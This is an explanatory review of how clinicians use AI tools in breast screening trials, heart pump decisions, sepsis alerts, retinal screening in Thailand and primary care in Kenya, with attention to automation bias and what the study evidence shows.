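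### Which context is really invisible to machines

Anichini and colleagues argue that there is an intrinsic gap between radiologists' understanding and what software can process, but their examples support a narrower claim, because several concern information that the hospital already had. A woman's breast surgery is in her medical record, and her earlier mammograms are in the image archive. Møhl writes that the Danish system did not use earlier images "at least in the current set-up", and that it analysed the two views of each breast separately, whereas radiologists combined them into a mental three-dimensional picture. A developer could supply all of this to a newer system, which would probably then recognise more scars as scars, although none of these field studies tested such a system. Clinical history made the radiologists in Agarwal's study slightly more accurate, so it is reasonable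 to expect that software could benefit from it too.

Other information usually goes unrecorded, such as exactly how a lump felt or how worried the patient sounded. A doctor could type in "hard, not hot, no fever", and the software could use it, but the doctor would first have to decide to examine the breast and know what to feel for.

That decision is closer to skill. One French radiologist had learned, after being caught out before, that certain cancer drugs can cause clots in the veins that are invisible unless one changes the display settings. A programmer could turn that knowledge into a rule once someone had explained it. It is much harder to write a rule for noticing that a case "doesn't match", or for judging which findings would help a particular surgeon and which would only cause alarm.

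A machine may still be able to learn a skill that people can't explain. Radiologists can't describe the cue behind gist, but it seems to lie in the image itself, so software could learn it from enough reliably labeled examples. Any radiologist can explain a surgical scar in a sentence, yet the French tool got it wrong because nobody had given it the woman's history. The phrase "tacit context" tends to conflate cues that people can't describe with cues that a tool doesn't receive.

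Giving a tool everything the radiologist knows also has a drawback. The resident who ruled out tuberculosis relied on the emergency doctor's notes. If those notes were wrong, a tool that had also received them might have made the same mistake, and the resident would have taken the matching result as confirmation. Without the notes, the tool was well placed to flag possible tuberculosis. A department could keep some of this protection by having the software assess the images alone, then again with the records, and showing the radiologist where the results differ.

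More data would also not preserve the radiologists' own skill. Trainees in the Danish service already see fewer ordinary mammograms, because they read only those that the AI system rates as medium or high risk. Most of these are normal too, but some senior radiologists worry that trainees also need to see low-risk ones to learn to read mammograms well.

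## AI as triage and as an extra reader in breast screening

Field studies show how radiologists respond to an AI system at work, but not whether it helps patients. To find that out, researchers have to add AI to a real service, let it affect patients' care, and wait until they know who was ill. They have done this most thoroughly in breast screening, with studies that cover hundreds of thousands of women and use AI at different points in the workflow.

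### Double reading and the consensus discussion

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists interpret every screening mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that found double reading detected 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. This is a modest gain on the five or six cancers a programme may find per 1,000 women, and double reading takes nearly twice the work. Many countries are short of breast radiologists.

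Programmes combine the two opinions in different ways. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, and they recall the woman only if the suspicion persists. At the 12 German sites in the study, about 12% of mammograms went to a conference, and about a third of those led to a recall. Double reading therefore catches cancers that one reader misses, and the conference removes many of the false alarms.

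In Skåne, in southern Sweden, the second reader can see the first reader's assessment and may anchor on it even without AI. Readers there refer only difficult cases to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. In the United States, a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram.

Four large studies have added AI to these routines: ScreenTrustCAD in Stockholm, MASAI in Skåne, PRAIM in Germany, and an American study of DeepHealth's software.

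| Study | When readers see the AI output | What happens when they disagree with it | Main error it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | In the consensus discussion | The discussion decides | A cancer that both radiologists miss |
| MASAI | Risk score before reading, marks after a first look | The reader decides or refers the case to a consensus meeting | A missed cancer in a high-risk woman |
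| PRAIM | "Normal" label before reading, alert only after clearing a suspicious case | The reader accepts or rejects the alert | A reader clearing a cancer that AI finds highly suspicious |
| DeepHealth | Marks and a suspicion category during reading | A specialist reviews suspicious cases that the reader cleared | A cancer that a single reader misses |

### An AI system as the third reader

In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI system from Lunit each read the mammograms of 54,991 women between April 2021 and June 2022. Any of the three could send a mammogram to the consensus discussion. AI could influence the radiologists only in that discussion, so their first readings were safe from automation bias. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues) reports what happened to each group of flagged mammograms. The last column of the table is derived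 from the paper's counts.

| Flagged by | Mammograms | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls | Cancers per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 | 5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 | 97 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 | 14 |
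| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 | 283 |

When only one of the three readers had flagged a mammogram, the woman was three times as likely to be recalled if that reader was a radiologist rather than the AI. But cancer was found more than six times as often in the women recalled after a flag from the AI alone. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers as saying this suggests "differential reliance" on AI and on a fellow radiologist. This may mean the radiologists were too reluctant to act on the AI's flags.

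The yields alone do not prove this. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI alone flags 80 women who each have a 25% chance of cancer and 1,800 who have almost none. One radiologist alone flags 260 women who each have a 3.5% chance and 1,600 who have almost none. If the people discussing these cases recalled every woman with a chance above 2%, they would recall 80 from the AI group and 260 from the radiologist group. The recall rates and yields would look much like Stockholm's, even though the same threshold was applied to both groups.

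The important figure is the number of cancers that remained among the 1,800 women whom AI alone had flagged and the discussion cleared. If the discussion had recalled 14.2% of the AI group, it would have recalled another 182 women. About six cancers among them would have matched the 3.4% yield of the recalls that started with one radiologist. Without a count of the cancers that appeared later, nobody can say whether those six existed. Dembrower and colleagues planned such an analysis. They acknowledge that mammograms flagged only by AI may have had less obvious signs.

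There is better evidence that the radiologists gave too little weight to the *absence* of an AI flag. They recalled 623 women whom AI had not flagged and found 18 cancers, a yield of 2.9%. Among the recalled women whom AI had flagged, the yield was about 30%. Since 2.9% is an average, at least some of the 623 women had a chance of cancer no higher than that. If the programme had recalled only women flagged by AI, it would have avoided nearly half of its recalls but missed about 8% of the cancers it found. Whether the radiologists were wrong to recall the 623 women depends on how many unnecessary recalls one would accept to find one of those cancers. Many American radiologists work with yields of 3% to 5%.

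Some of the cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some in situ cancers never cause harm. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that, counting only invasive cancers, the yield was 13% for AI alone and about 3% for one radiologist alone. This gap is smaller than the one for all cancers but still large.

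Because all three readers read every mammogram, the researchers could also estimate the results of other combinations. One radiologist plus AI would have found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. The hospital later replaced one of its two radiologists with AI. In a vendor announcement published by Imaging Technology News (2024), Dembrower said that this had cut the wait for a clinical mammogram from five or six weeks to nothing. With only one human reader, the hospital depends more on AI to catch cancers that reader misses, so dismissing a correct AI flag in the discussion is a more serious error.

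### Independent AI or marks on the screen

An experiment in Tuscany compared AI as an independent reader with AI whose output radiologists could see while they read. In *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*, Brancato, Magni and colleagues tested 26 radiologists on 150 examinations, 30 of which showed cancer. They then simulated double reading by counting a case as positive if either reader had flagged it.

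| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 69.2% | 90.8% |
| AI alone | 83.3% | 89.3% |
| One radiologist who sees the AI output | 84.5% | 91.8% |
| Two independent radiologists | 87.4% | 84.0% |
| One radiologist and AI, independently | 91.8% | 83.0% |

The independent arrangement found more cancers than a radiologist who saw the AI's output, but raised about twice as many false alarms. The simulation had no consensus discussion, in which radiologists would have dismissed many of these false alarms and, judging by Stockholm's results, perhaps some cancers too. Such a simulation can therefore show how many cancers AI would bring to the radiologists' attention, but not how many women they would recall.

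Independent reading also fails to protect a programme if the AI system's threshold is wrong for that programme's mammograms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British researchers ran Google's system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, its scores shifted enough to require a new threshold. In a retrospective simulation, replacing the second reader with the same system had raised detection by 17.7%. A hospital that relied on this figure without checking the threshold on its own mammograms might get a very different result.

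### Risk scores that decide how many people read

MASAI is the only one of the four studies that randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. It used the Transpara system at four sites, and all the reading took place at one hospital. The procedure was as follows:

1. A radiographer takes the mammogram, and a computer randomly assigns the woman to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading without AI.
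2. In the AI group, the system gives the examination a risk score from 1 to 10. It also labels about the top 1% as extra high risk.
3. One radiologist reads examinations with scores of 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
4. The radiologist can see the score from the start, but reads the images without any marks.
5. For scores of 8 to 10, the radiologist then turns on marks that show suspicious areas, each with its own score.
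6. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her or refers the case to a consensus meeting. The instructions are to recall extra-high-risk women unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists therefore see the AI's score before they judge the images and its marks afterwards. Many researchers would also hide the score until then to avoid automation bias, but Lång and colleagues wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when the score was low and to miss fewer cancers when it was high.

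*Reader bias in breast cancer screening* also supports the idea that expectations change how readily radiologists flag a mammogram. In a test where half the women had cancer, radiologists flagged 59% of 758 mammograms. The radiologists who first read the same mammograms in ordinary screening had flagged only 34%. With AI, the radiologists in the test flagged 46%, and their specificity rose from 67% to 85% while their sensitivity fell from 84% to 78%. A bias that prevents false alarms can therefore also cause missed cancers, and MASAI had to test which effect was larger in practice.

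Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers found at screening in the full trial. The final results followed in January 2026, when Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. (Jessie Gommers also led the eye-tracking study of radiologists using AI.)

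| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False alarms that led to recall | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. Lång and colleagues estimated that among the first 80,000 women, the fewer readings saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's working time, assuming 50 examinations an hour. The number of consensus meetings barely changed, although the researchers had feared that a radiologist reading alone might be anxious and refer more cases.

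The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did so. This is good evidence that replacing most double reading with AI and one radiologist did not lead to many more interval cancers, but not yet evidence that it reduced them. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive only.

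The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and it rises when screening finds more cancers, even if just as many appear later. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been

$$\frac{338}{338 + 93} = 78.4\%$$

More than two thirds of the 6.7-point improvement would have remained. Because women were assigned at random, about the same number in each group probably had cancer, but doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group. Some women in the other group may still have undiagnosed cancers that a later screening round will find or that would never have harmed them.

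The types of cancer suggest that much of the extra detection was useful. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ. There was no increase in the lowest-grade form of ductal carcinoma in situ, which is the least likely to become dangerous. But the analysis covered only one screening round per woman. Later rounds would show whether earlier detection reduces the number of advanced cancers.

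### How closely radiologists followed the scores

The MASAI radiologists often overruled high AI scores. Although told to recall nearly all extra-high-risk women, they recalled only 38.9%. Hernström and colleagues credit this selectiveness with keeping false alarms down.

Overruling the AI may also have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Among the first 40,000 women screened with AI in MASAI, 490 were extra-high-risk. The radiologists recalled 189 of them and found 136 cancers, so they were clearly good at choosing whom to recall. But they cleared the other 301, and the published results don't include how many of those women later had an interval cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian screening data, the version of the AI system used in MASAI gave its highest score, 10, to 45% of the women who went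 on to have an interval cancer. Some of MASAI's 82 interval cancers therefore probably occurred in women whose high scores the radiologists had overruled. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would not be reasonable, because it would more than triple the recall rate.

Over-reliance is more likely at the low end of the scale, where a low score leads the only reader to expect nothing. The potential harm is limited because cancer is so rare there. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 30,464 had scores of 1 to 7, and the radiologists found six cancers among them, about one in 5,000. They found cancer in one in 14 women with a score of 10, and those women still had two readers.

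There may have been more cancers than the six that were found. The researchers did not run the AI system on the control group's mammograms, so it is unknown how many cancers two radiologists working without its scores found among comparable low-risk women.

### Normal labels and a safety net

PRAIM took place at 12 German screening sites and included 461,818 women. Two radiologists still read each mammogram, but they could use a viewer with two AI features made by the Berlin company Vara. The first labelled more than half of all mammograms "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. The second, the safety net, appeared only when a radiologist had cleared a mammogram that the AI rated highly suspicious. It showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

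The safety net adds a second reading by AI in the cases where a missed cancer is most likely. Radiologists see its alert only after forming their own opinion, and those who have already flagged the case never see it. They see the "normal" label before forming an opinion, and Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that it "may exploit automation bias" to prevent unnecessary recalls.

In the AI group of 260,739 women, 3,959 mammograms were suspicious enough for an alert, and the viewer displayed the alert for 2,233 of them. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts and rejected the rest. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The second radiologist might have flagged some of these cancers independently, so Eisemann and colleagues' claim that they would otherwise have been missed is probably too strong. The outcomes for women whose alerts the radiologists rejected were still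 unknown.

The comparison with ordinary double reading is less reliable than in MASAI, because radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the mammograms labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The usual software had a better zoom and made annotations easier to share in the consensus conference. As a result, the control group had a larger share of the suspicious mammograms.

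The researchers had to change their analysis to correct for this. They gave most weight to mammograms that, judging by the AI label and the pair of radiologists, were about equally likely to end up in either group. The correction made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, uncorrected | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
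| Recalls, uncorrected | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After the correction, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recall was about the same. Without the correction, the AI group had clearly more recalls and only about 8% more cancers found. The correction is sensible, and the result held in several alternative analyses, but the correction can't account for every reason a radiologist might have had for switching software. More than half of the additional cancers were in situ. Detection of invasive cancer was 5.2 per 1,000 with AI and 4.8 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

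PRAIM provides something that MASAI does not, because Vara's software labelled the mammograms in both groups. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 women with a normal label. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164. The detection rates were 0.13 and 0.23 per 1,000. At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found

$$154{,}891 \times \frac{25}{107{,}164} \approx 36$$

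cancers instead of 20. The missing 16 are what one would expect if the label made radiologists less careful. They read these mammograms quickly, in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for mammograms with neither a label nor an alert.

However, with so few cancers the difference is on the border of what chance could produce, and different radiologists may have read the two groups. If the normal label had simply reassured radiologists, they would probably have recalled fewer of the normal-labelled women in the AI group than in the control group, but they recalled slightly more (12 per 1,000 compared with 11). Even if the label did cause all 16 misses, the safety net led to 204 diagnoses in the same group.

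Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms labelled normal, which is the separation of roles that Rajpurkar and Topol favour. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. The only detections lost would have been the 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the label, and radiologists would have had less than half as much to read.

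### A second look for American radiologists

Most women in the United States have their mammograms read by a single radiologist, often a generalist rather than a breast specialist. *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance* (McCabe, Louis and colleagues, 2025) compared 577,742 examinations from before and after 109 facilities introduced DeepHealth's software. The full paper appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

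*Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine used in the same deployment. While the radiologist reads, the software draws boxes around suspicious areas and places each examination in one of four categories of suspicion. If the radiologist clears an examination that scores above a threshold, a breast specialist reviews it. If the specialist also finds it suspicious, they send feedback to the original radiologist, who makes the final decision. This was a form of double reading reserved for cases where the radiologist's reading conflicted with the AI score, and specialists reviewed 8% of the examinations.

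The 60 general radiologists found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 examinations before the change and 4.99 after. The 35 breast specialists' rate rose from 4.47 to 4.76 with AI, which was not a statistically significant improvement (Hall, 2026, *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*). The general radiologists' recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.4%, but a larger share of the recalled women had cancer. Across all radiologists, Louis and colleagues' figures imply about six additional recalls for each additional cancer, compared with 23 recalls per cancer before the change.

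Specialists were now checking some of the general radiologists' work, and the study did not measure how many of the extra cancers were found because of the AI marks and how many because of this review. The results therefore do not show that the marks made general radiologists perform like specialists. Hospitals that buy the software without arranging the review might not find as many extra cancers. Hall reports that the editorial published with the study questioned whether the review was efficient.

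The design is also weaker than MASAI's. Detection before and after the change might have differed for reasons unrelated to AI, although the researchers adjusted for several patient and radiologist characteristics. The radiologists knew that a specialist might review their decisions, which could have made them recall more women. The study had no data on interval cancers, so it can't show how many cancers the workflow missed. The lead author is employed by DeepHealth.

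### Why a good programme can still contain automation bias

Taib's readers missed many more cancers when AI had not marked them, yet detection rose in all of these programmes. Pesapane attributes the difference between Taib's experiment and the American study to "the human being reading beside" the AI. But the results could differ even if radiologists behaved identically in both, because AI's mistakes were common in the experiment and are much rarer in screening.

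Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 women in a programme have cancer, and AI marks the cancer in 850 of them.

| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 850 cancers that AI marks | 680 (80%) | 748 (88%) |
| 150 cancers that AI misses | 60 (40%) | 30 (20%) |
| All 1,000 cancers | 740 (74%) | 778 (78%) |

The radiologists in this example show severe automation bias, finding only half as many of the unmarked cancers as they would have found alone. The programme still finds 38 more cancers, because a small improvement on marked cancers applies to far more women. Even a 32-point fall on the unmarked cancers, as large as in Taib's experiment, would lower the programme's sensitivity by only 4.8 points, which a six-point gain on the marked cancers would outweigh.

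However, AI can harm some women even as it helps others and improves the programme overall. In the example, at least 30 women have a missed cancer that a radiologist would have found without AI, and the programme's overall results would not identify these women. The older CAD software also helped some women and harmed others, but its gains were too small to outweigh its harms.

The balance can also change over time. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely on AI too much once studies have shown it to be safe. In MASAI, detection was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to trust the system as they saw which of the recalled women had cancer, though the change is small enough to be due to chance. More trust would help radiologists detect the cancers AI marks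 but make them more likely to overlook those it misses.

MASAI could test for this harm better than PRAIM's comparison of normal-labelled women. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms to test newer software on them. If they also ran the original AI system on the control group's mammograms, they could compare how many low-score cancers radiologists found with and without seeing the scores, in randomly assigned groups. Low-score women had two readers in the control group but one in the AI group, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of showing the score and removing the second reader. It could detect only a large loss, because such cancers are few. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found just 36 cancers in those with scores of 1 to 9.

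## Tools built to fit existing clinical routines

A breast screening programme can decide exactly when AI output appears, because a reader has to view every mammogram on a screen and record a decision about it. Many other medical decisions have no such fixed point, because doctors make them in corridors, at bedsides and over the phone. They may never open a tool that runs only on request. Four teams tried to solve this problem by attaching a tool to something clinicians already did, such as preparing for a meeting or typing up notes.

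### Predictions in the corner of a slide

A ventricular assist device is an implanted pump that takes over part of a failing heart's work. It is the only chance of living longer for many patients who cannot have a transplant, but many recipients die soon after the surgery. In *Unremarkable AI*, Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019) set out to design a tool that would predict how a patient would fare, although the doctors it was meant for did not think they needed it.

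Earlier fieldwork at three hospitals found that doctors saw most implant decisions as textbook cases. Senior cardiologists and surgeons made these decisions on ward rounds or in the hallway, rarely near a computer. Nurse practitioners, social workers and coordinators did use computers, but they had little say in the decisions. Both groups attended a regular meeting where the team discussed candidates for the pump, usually with patient data on a projector.

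Yang and colleagues therefore designed software that would produce the slide for that meeting from a patient's medical record. A small chart of the patient's predicted survival appeared in the top right corner. If the prediction matched the doctors' view, they could ignore it. If it didn't, everyone in the room would see the conflict, and the senior doctors might feel obliged to explain their reasoning. The researchers took the idea from "unremarkable computing", technology that fits a routine so well that people hardly notice it.

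They then took a mock-up to three hospitals, two of them from the earlier fieldwork. None would allow predictions for real candidates, because the predictions might influence a life-and-death decision, so the researchers used invented cases in which two clinicians had combined details from former patients. They interviewed nine cardiologists or surgeons and eight of the less senior staff, and a doctor presented the slide in meetings at two hospitals.

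Nobody objected to having a prediction in the meeting. One senior doctor liked the idea of a model trained on thousands of cases, since doctors see far fewer and give too much weight to the most recent ones. But each presentation ended in a long, awkward silence. The doctors said they could not judge a patient from data alone. One surgeon said that a very sick but highly motivated patient can do better than a less sick, unmotivated one, and that doctors need "eyeball tests" to tell. Much of the discussion turned to the model instead. When the doctors learned that it had not been tested in clinical trials, some said the researchers were wasting their time.

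They also read the same chart in opposite ways. Some concluded that a pump would be futile, others that the patient needed one immediately, and one called the chart meaningless because every candidate's chart would look like that. The chart showed expected survival if surgeons implanted the pump now, but not whether waiting would be better. Several doctors wanted to know which factors they could change to improve the patient's chances. They couldn't learn this from the model, because a factor that helps predict death does not necessarily cause it.

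The less senior staff were the most enthusiastic, because the software would spare them preparing slides and give them something to point to. They looked after patients who had done badly with a pump and often doubted that another implant was wise, but they seldom contradicted a surgeon. A nurse practitioner wanted "something visual for anybody to see" that would slow the meeting down.

Yang and colleagues' study had no real patients, so it could not show whether a conflicting prediction would make clinicians pause. One hospital's experience suggests another risk, that staff may not notice when a model is badly calibrated. For a year, its staff typed each patient's data into a nationally validated model and showed the result at meetings. They stopped after two journal articles reported that such models were badly calibrated. Apparently nobody had noticed this from the hospital's own results,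 which is understandable because even the largest centre in the study implanted only a little over 100 pumps a year.

### A nurse on the telephone

Sepsis is a harmful reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, about one in five admitted patients develop it, and about one in ten of those die in hospital. An early attempt to warn doctors used pop-ups in the electronic record. For some high-risk patients, the pop-up appeared more than 100 times a day. Staff cancelled 86% of the pop-ups, and patients' outcomes did not improve.

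Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, describe the replacement, Sepsis Watch, which they helped to build. It works as follows:

1. A deep-learning model estimates every hour how likely each emergency patient is to develop sepsis.
2. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team, working outside the emergency department, monitors the results on a tablet.
3. The nurse telephones the emergency physician about each patient who is at high risk or already meets the criteria for sepsis.
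4. If the physician decides to treat, the nurse checks that staff complete each step of the recommended treatment.

The team included the last step because the hospital's clinicians thought most failures in sepsis care came from poor follow-up, not missed diagnoses. The model's scores come without explanations, which the team did not consider a priority, partly because experts disagree about what counts as sepsis.

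At the threshold for "high risk", 20% of the model's warnings were right. According to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a later review, an average of seven patients a day were at high risk and 14 met the criteria for sepsis. One call per patient would mean about 21 calls a day across the department, far fewer than the old pop-ups.

The designers had expected nurses to look at the tablet and call the physician. Instead, the nurses began reading each patient's chart first so they could answer the physician's questions. Sendak and colleagues count this among the practices that made the tool usable, along with the "emotional labor" of dealing with physicians.

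For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians. One nurse described a typical call, in which the nurse gives a name, asks how the physician is, mentions the patient's cough and the tests and antibiotics already ordered, and only then asks, "Are you thinking sepsis?" The details show that the nurse already knows about the patient, and the question leaves the diagnosis to the physician. At first, some physicians asked whether the call was related to a lawsuit. They worried that they could face a malpractice claim if they declined to treat a patient who then developed sepsis. Nurses also found it hard to press a point with physicians who had never met them.

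Reading the chart first let nurses check the model's warning, but it took time. Some waited for more information to appear in the record before they felt confident enough to call, which used up part of the lead time an early warning is supposed to provide.

The physicians were less impressed than the nurses. One described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow", and even less helpful when it contained nothing new. Another said that ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call an hour later. If so, the calls partly reflected the physician's own suspicion. A physician also recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call. But one said that imagining the Sepsis Watch staff "looking down on me" had made them more vigilant.

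Sendak and colleagues report that clinicians may have trusted the model too much at first and adjusted later. They give no figures for how often physicians agreed with a warning, so readers cannot tell whether the adjustment went far enough or too far.

Less is known about the effect on patients. When Sendak and colleagues wrote, a preregistered evaluation was still under way. The later review says the pilot improved adherence to treatment guidelines, but the only figures it gives (62% of patients received antibiotics within three hours and 90% had blood cultures taken) describe care before Sepsis Watch started. The nurses believed that care had improved, partly because the project team had shown them data on the program's success. Four of the 15 people interviewed had also helped to develop the program.

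### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Google's system in Thailand screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. It ran into problems before anyone had a result to agree or disagree with. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (2020), by Emma Beede and colleagues, is a study of nurses who used the system in clinics.

The system rejected photographs below a set quality, a sensible precaution because a guess from a blurred image could miss disease. But the nurses had to take the photographs in whatever rooms they had, and poor lighting lowered the quality. Slow internet connections delayed results while other patients waited. A quick result was not always welcome, because a referral could mean a long trip to a hospital. Each of these problems added work to the nurses' already busy routine.

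Sivaraman and colleagues cite the study as an example of barriers that measures of reliance cannot explain. A nurse who gets no result can't rely on one too much or too little. Researchers would miss this problem in an experiment that supplied clear photographs and instant answers, however carefully they planted errors in it.

### A checker that reads the notes

In Kenya, clinical officers provide most primary care. After three years of training and a supervised internship year, they treat patients of all ages with any kind of complaint. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult to check clinical officers' work.

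The first version, in 2024, used a large language model to comment on a visit when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. In the second version, OpenAI's GPT-4o automatically reads the notes so far whenever a clinician finishes a part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and returns one of three colours. A green tick means no concerns. The clinician may open or ignore a yellow bell but must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing, though the decision stays with them.

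Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how much they had to adjust the tool to fit clinicians' routines. The team first considered checking the notes only when a patient was about to leave for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. An early version showed nothing when it found no problems, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming, and the team added the green tick. Red alerts for gaps in the patient's history were reasonable but so frequent that the team had to relax the standard.

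Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians in each of 15 clinics from January to April 2025. For the others, the tool ran silently and recorded the colours they would have seen. The study covers 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made errors, relative to those without it.

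| Type of error | First month | Main period (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

In the first month, the reductions for diagnosis and treatment could easily have been due to chance. Clinicians also left many warnings unresolved. In 35% to 40% of visits, the final check of at least one part of the notes was still red, about the same as in the group that could not see the colours.

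Penda then began what it calls active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and managers told clinicians how often they left a visit in red and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it. Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer of the mistakes that trigger a warning. The share of visits in which any part of the notes was red on its first check fell from 45% to 35%. Coaching probably explains much of the improvement, but not all of it, because engineers had also made the tool faster and adjusted its thresholds during the first month.

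In absolute terms, the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. Combined with the relative reductions, these figures imply that the physicians found a meaningful error in the treatment plan in about 57% of visits without the tool and about 49% with it.

### What a green tick is worth

The colours tracked the quality of care. The next table shows how often the physicians found an error, grouped by the final colour for that part of the notes. It includes visits where the clinician could not see the colour.

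| Final colour | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The physicians judged that a third of the treatment plans with a green tick still contained an error. A clinician who takes the tick to mean that the plan is sound is much like a radiologist reassured by an unmarked mammogram. Korom and colleagues did not test whether clinicians checked their own work less carefully after a green tick. Penda could run a rough test with the silent records by comparing the errors that followed a green first check in the two groups.

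These error rates are uncertain, because two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance would predict. Such disagreement would make a real difference between the groups harder to detect. It is unlikely to have created a false one, because the raters did not know who had the tool.

It matters more that the physicians saw only the notes. A clinician who responds to a warning by writing down an examination they had already done will get a better rating without changing the patient's care. The largest improvement was in history and examination, where this could easily happen. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

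Ranking clinicians by how many visits they leave in red also gives those who want a good score a reason to follow red warnings even when they are wrong. By the end of the study, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates left no visits in red. They may have used the tool very well or may have stopped questioning its warnings.

### The randomised trial

A more independent trial started at Penda four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

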